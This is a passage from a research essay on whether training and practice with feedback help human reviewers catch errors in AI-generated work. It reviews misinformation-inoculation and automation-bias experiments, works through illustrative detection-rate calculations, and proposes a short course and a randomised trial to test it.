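Some of the better results also come from easier tests. Changing an intention or rejecting an incomplete prompt takes less skill than finding a false statement in a fluent answer. Even the studies that used wrong answers presented them one at a time and asked for a decision on each, so people knew when to look for errors. Reviewers of a long report have to notice for themselves where to look. In Wang and colleagues' mock feeds, this was difficult even for people who had just watched a video about manipulation.

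None of the studies in the table tested people more than two days after the lesson, so they can't show whether the effects last for weeks or fade as quickly as those of *Bad News*. The workshop's results after two days are mildly encouraging, because people who watched an inoculation video without an early test showed no benefit at 48 hours. Practising during the workshop may have helped pupils remember it, as an early test does. A disclaimer can stay on the screen, so people don't have to remember it, but Bo and colleagues' participants saw it for only four questions, whereas a reviewer might see it every day for months.

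## Would practice on real AI errors work better, and how many more would a reviewer catch?

Most AI literacy lessons describe errors and leave people to apply the descriptions. A trainer could instead give people examples to judge and tell them after each one whether they were right. Psychologists have taught people to distinguish bird species, painters and X-ray findings this way. In related experiments, people learned to recognise strings of letters that followed hidden rules they could not state. Practice might therefore teach reviewers things that no trainer could put into words.

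In experiments with news headlines, practice with feedback helped people who had just played an inoculation game, but did not clearly help people who had no lesson first. Because these experiments used headlines rather than AI-generated work, they can suggest how to train reviewers but not how well the training would work.

### Practice without a lesson

Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, randomly assigned 282 people in the United States to four groups. Two groups practised judging 42 headlines, half of them true, and learned after each one whether they were right. One of these groups used a plain version, and the other used a version with brighter colours, a progress bar, a chatty narrator and badges. The third group played *Bad News*, and the fourth had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new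 headlines, half of them true.

None of the training made a detectable difference. The average AUC, which measures how well people tell true headlines from false ones, was 0.81 for the practice group with badges and 0.79 for the other three groups. The data were about 38 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. The test was fairer than most earlier ones, because it had 18 true headlines and pilot work had found them about as familiar as the false ones.

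This makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. For the two practice groups combined, the published averages and standard deviations imply a benefit of practice between −0.03 and 0.05 in AUC. A rise of 0.04 in AUC would correspond to a rise of about 0.2 in d′.

People did not seem to improve during the practice either. In the first batch of 14 headlines, they accepted true headlines 60 percentage points more often than false ones, but by the third batch the gap had fallen to 51 points. Everyone saw the batches in the same order, so the third may have been harder. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues also suspect that the practice was too short, because successful experiments of this kind usually show people more examples and repeat them.

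Another possible reason is that the practice headlines showed their source and the test headlines did not. The researchers removed the sources so that people would have to judge the headline itself, but anyone who had learned to look at the source could not use that lesson on the test. Reviewers can usually look up a source, so this problem would not affect them.

The false headlines may also have had too little in common. Birds of the same species look alike, but two false headlines may share nothing except being false. Untrained people did much better than chance, so the headlines must have contained some clues, but perhaps not ones that people could learn from 42 examples. Practice at sorting AI output by appearance could fail for the same reason, so reviewers would have to practise carrying out checks instead.

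The game features were not worth the effort. Only 43 per cent of people who used the version with badges said they would do it again, compared with 56 per cent for *Bad News* and 69 per cent for the plain version. The badges may have failed to motivate people because they came automatically at the end of each batch, however well people had done.

### Feedback after a game

*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments that added practice to a lesson. People rated 12 social media posts, played the game *Bad News* and then rated 12 different posts. Some were told after each post in the second set whether they had been right, while the control group got no feedback. A week later, everyone rated the first 12 posts again, having never been told the answers to them.

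The first experiment had 191 participants. In the second, which had 312, Leder and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. One group learned only whether each rating was right or wrong. Another also saw the ideal rating, which was always 1 for a false post and 7 for a true one. A third had to name the manipulation technique as well. The supplement, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment for Gamified Misinformation Interventions*, gives these average reliability ratings out of 7. The last column shows how much further apart the ratings of true and false posts were after a week.

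| Group | False posts, before and a week later | True posts, before and a week later | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no feedback | 3.29, 3.09 | 5.77, 5.63 | 0.06 |
| Experiment 1, feedback | 3.41, 2.71 | 5.94, 5.97 | 0.73 |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 3.11, 2.73 | 5.78, 5.62 | 0.22 |
| Experiment 2, right or wrong only | 3.11, 2.43 | 5.72, 5.60 | 0.56 |
| Experiment 2, with the ideal rating | 3.27, 2.27 | 5.64, 5.48 | 0.84 |
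| Experiment 2, with naming the technique | 3.28, 2.67 | 5.78, 5.84 | 0.67 |

The gap grew more in every group that had feedback, and the difference was still there after a week. This is more encouraging than most results on *Bad News*, but the largest gains overstate the benefit. Players who see that the ideal answer is always 1 or 7 learn to use the ends of the scale, which widens the gap even if their judgement stays the same. The first experiment had a similar problem, because players got praise only for ratings near the ends. Simple "right or wrong" feedback avoids this problem, and with it the gap grew by 0.34 points more than in the control group.

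Leder and colleagues write that feedback also increased trust in real news, but the average ratings of true posts hardly changed. Most of the gain came from lower ratings of false posts. The test contained only three true posts, which people already rated close to 6 out of 7, so it shows little about how people would rate posts that are less obviously true.

Naming the technique had no clear advantage. The group that did this lowered its ratings of false posts less than the other feedback groups did, though it also rated true posts slightly higher. At the end, it was not significantly better than the others at identifying techniques. The researchers suggest that trying to guess the technique may have distracted people from judging the post. This is a reason for reviewers to spend more practice time on judging whether an output is faulty and learning how to check it, and less on naming the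 error.

The researchers then built shorter feedback exercises into *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, a similar game in which players stir up conflict in a peaceful town. Without feedback, *Harmony Square* players rated both true and false posts almost 0.4 points lower after the game. With feedback on five practice headlines, they rated false posts 0.19 points lower and true posts 0.77 points higher. Players who rejected a true practice headline were warned against being too sceptical. Feedback seems to have corrected the general suspicion that these games can cause.

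These later studies are weaker evidence because the people with and without feedback played in different months and were not randomly assigned. The improvement also looks smaller when measured by AUC, with d = 0.39 for *Harmony Square* and 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 in the three *Bad News* studies.

One possible reason feedback helped here but not in the Southampton experiment is that *Bad News* players had just learned six techniques. The false posts in the randomised experiments used those techniques, so feedback could teach players when to apply what they had learned. Southampton's practice groups had not had a lesson beforehand. If this explanation is right, learning about types and practising on examples work better together than separately. But Leder and colleagues never tested feedback without a game, so they can't tell how much the game contributed.

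They doubt that many people would choose to do a feedback exercise on its own. That matters for a public campaign, but an employer can make the exercise part of the job.

### Experiencing failures during training

Like reviewers, people who monitor machines have little reason to check an automated aid that is usually right. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the alarm failed to sound, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

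Experiencing the missed alarms made people check more carefully for faults the system had not reported, and they overlooked fewer of them. But they did not check the system's diagnoses any more carefully, and they followed wrong diagnoses, which they had not experienced, as often as the others did.

With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on how people handled diagnoses. Still, the result fits the *Bad News* experiment, in which little protection carried over to headlines that didn't use the game's techniques. It suggests that a reviewer who has practised only on invented sources may still overlook what a summary leaves out. A course would need practice cases for each type of error it is meant to cover.

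The comparison also supports letting people experience failures instead of only hearing about them. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how experience with an aid affects the way people use it, varying how long people worked with the aid before it failed and whether this was their first or second failure. They concluded that failures affect people more strongly than good experiences do. A trainer could use this effect, but a few striking failures might also make reviewers distrust sound work.

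The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid when it is wrong, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The fall in overlooked faults among Bahner's participants shows that training can reduce some of these errors, but not that it can eliminate them. The review also finds that experts and teams are affected, so hiring specialists or adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. People check automated work least when other tasks compete for their attention, so an employer who trains reviewers but gives them no time to check will probably get little from the training.

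### Practising through conversation

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, had people practice by arguing with a chatbot. The chatbot presents a misconception, such as the claim that brushing your teeth every day harms the enamel, and asks the user to find evidence against it. If the user asks for the answer, the chatbot usually encourages them to look for it themselves.

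Each of the 61 participants worked through four health and nature topics. They discussed one with the chatbot, wrote refutations of misconceptions about another, read a supportive essay on a third and had no lesson on the fourth. After each lesson they read a persuasive but misleading text. Their certainty in the true belief then fell, on a 15-point scale, by 0.50 points with the chatbot, 1.62 with writing, 1.80 with reading and 2.18 with no lesson.

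The chatbot did significantly better than no lesson, but its lead over reading and writing became significant only after the researchers subtracted how far each person's certainty had fallen without a lesson. This is puzzling because subtracting the same number from two of a person's scores doesn't change the difference between them. Perhaps the result changed because the researchers removed different extreme scores in the two analyses. The averages also don't add up. With the chatbot, certainty rose by 0.24 points during the lesson and fell by 0.50 after the misleading text, yet the reported fall over the whole lesson is 1.35.

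When Szabó and colleagues allowed for differences between topics as well as between people, none of the lessons was reliably better than no lesson. They also tested people straight after each lesson, and measured how sure people were of a belief, not whether they could find an error. A chatbot that keeps asking "How could you check that?" might be a convenient way to practise, but there is no good evidence yet that it would train reviewers better than written exercises.

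### How many more errors would a reviewer catch?

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI outputs, of which 20 are faulty. The reviewer catches half of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 180 sound ones. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. They give a d′ of 0.84:

d′ = z(50%) − z(20%) = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84

Now suppose training raises d′ by 0.2, to 1.04. Financial incentives had about that large an effect in the preprint that pooled individual participants' data, where the estimated effect of inoculation was much smaller. If the reviewer still flags 20 per cent of sound outputs, z of the new hit rate is 1.04 − 0.84 = 0.2, so the reviewer catches 57.9 per cent of errors.

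The table compares this with a reviewer who becomes just suspicious enough to catch the same number of errors, and with one who uses the better judgement to flag fewer sound outputs.

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs caught, of 20 | Sound outputs wrongly flagged, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 36 |
| d′ up by 0.2, same false-alarm rate | 11.6 | 36 |
| Only more suspicious, d′ unchanged | 11.6 | 47 |
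| d′ up by 0.2, same hit rate | 10 | 27 |

Training helps a reviewer catch between one and two more errors per 200 outputs. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious catches as many but flags 11 more sound outputs. If each flag takes 15 minutes to resolve, the extra flags add nearly three hours of work.

An employer would struggle to see this gain in one reviewer's record, because chance alone would typically change the number of errors caught by about two from one batch of 20 faulty outputs to the next.

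The gain would also shrink as people forget the training. If half of the rise in d′ remains, the reviewer catches 10.8 errors. If the rise fades as quickly as the effect of *Bad News*, about a third of it remains after nine days and the reviewer catches 10.5, half an error more than before training. These are not forecasts, because the *Bad News* figures describe ratings of false headlines, and a gain in d′ might fade at a different rate.

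It would also be wrong to treat a Cohen's d from the earlier experiments as a rise in d′ in this calculation, because Cohen's d depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose training raises every reviewer's d′ by 0.2. That is a Cohen's d of 0.5 in a team whose d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, but only 0.2 in a team whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.

The calculation assumes that reviewers judge outputs by how suspicious they seem. Looking something up can help far more. Suppose 8 of the 20 faulty outputs contain an invented source, and the reviewer learns to look up every reference. The reviewer then catches those 8 and half of the other 12, or 14 in total. A reviewer who does this for only half of the outputs should still catch about 12, slightly more than the reviewer whose d′ rose by 0.2.

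But if each output had five references and each reference took one minute to look up, checking all 200 outputs would take nearly 17 hours, though software could do some of this work. Looking up references would also add very little if most of the errors were omissions.

### What a course could look like

The evidence does not justify a large training programme yet, but it does justify trying a short course, perhaps an hour long at first. It could have these parts:

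1. **Types and checks.** The trainer teaches four or five types of error, each with the action that exposes it. For an invented source, reviewers look up the reference and read the relevant passage. For untested code, they run it on new inputs. Errors that need the same check belong together, even if their causes differ.
2. **Practice on whole outputs.** Reviewers judge several dozen examples and carry out the checks themselves. At least half of the examples should be sound, including some that look odd but turn out to be correct. Some of the faulty ones should look perfect. Every type of error needs its own examples, since experience with one kind of failure may not help with another.
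3. **Feedback after every example.** Reviewers learn whether they were right and which check would have settled the matter. They hear about sound work they rejected as well as errors they missed. Badges are optional, and rewards for extreme confidence are a bad idea.
4. **A booster after about a week.** A short reminder explains the checks again, and reviewers then try them on new cases. The reminder is worth including because the memory video was the only booster that seemed to improve detection. The new cases also give reviewers practice in noticing when a check applies.
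5. **Updated cases.** Trainers replace examples when models change and drop types of error that have become rare. They also add errors that reviewers recently missed at work.

If half of the practice examples contain errors, people could learn to expect errors everywhere. The trainer should therefore finish with a batch in which errors are about as common as they are at work. Reviewers also need a checklist while they work, because people often fail to apply a lesson without a reminder.

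Each part of this course has some experimental support, but most of it comes from experiments with headlines or simulated machinery. The full course could work better than any single part, or it could be too much to remember.

### How to test it

A trial should randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One takes the full course, one practises on the same examples with the same feedback but without the lesson on types, and a control group spends the same time on an unrelated lesson. The practice-only group should be told only whether each judgement was right, because feedback that named the check would teach part of the lesson.

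The test should use outputs from a model and a subject that did not appear in training. An even better test would include all four combinations of familiar or new model with familiar or new subject. If the training fails on new material, researchers could then tell whether the model or the subject made the difference.

Separate groups should take the test on the day of the course and 10, 30 and 90 days later, because testing the same people repeatedly would slow the fading. If the trial includes the booster, the researchers need to compare people with and without it after the same delay.

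Three kinds of training and four delays make 12 groups. In the Southampton experiment, the variation in people's AUCs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 in d′. If reviewers vary as much, the trial would need about 220 people in each group, or about 2,650 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in d′ between two groups. A trial with about 660 people could compare the three kinds of training averaged over all the delays, but it would provide little information about how fast the benefit fades.

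Each person could judge 40 outputs, half of them faulty, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of d′. They should also review one long document with only a few errors and no prompts, because that is closer to their job. The researchers should record which checks people make, how long the checks take and what people decide afterwards, so that a doubt settled by a quick check does not count as a mistake.

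Comparing the full course with practice alone would show whether teaching the types of error adds anything. If the practice-only group does just as well, trainers can leave out the lesson and spend the time on more examples. If only the full course helps with new models and subjects, that would be the first direct evidence that people can learn to spot AI errors the way inoculation games are supposed to teach them to spot manipulation.
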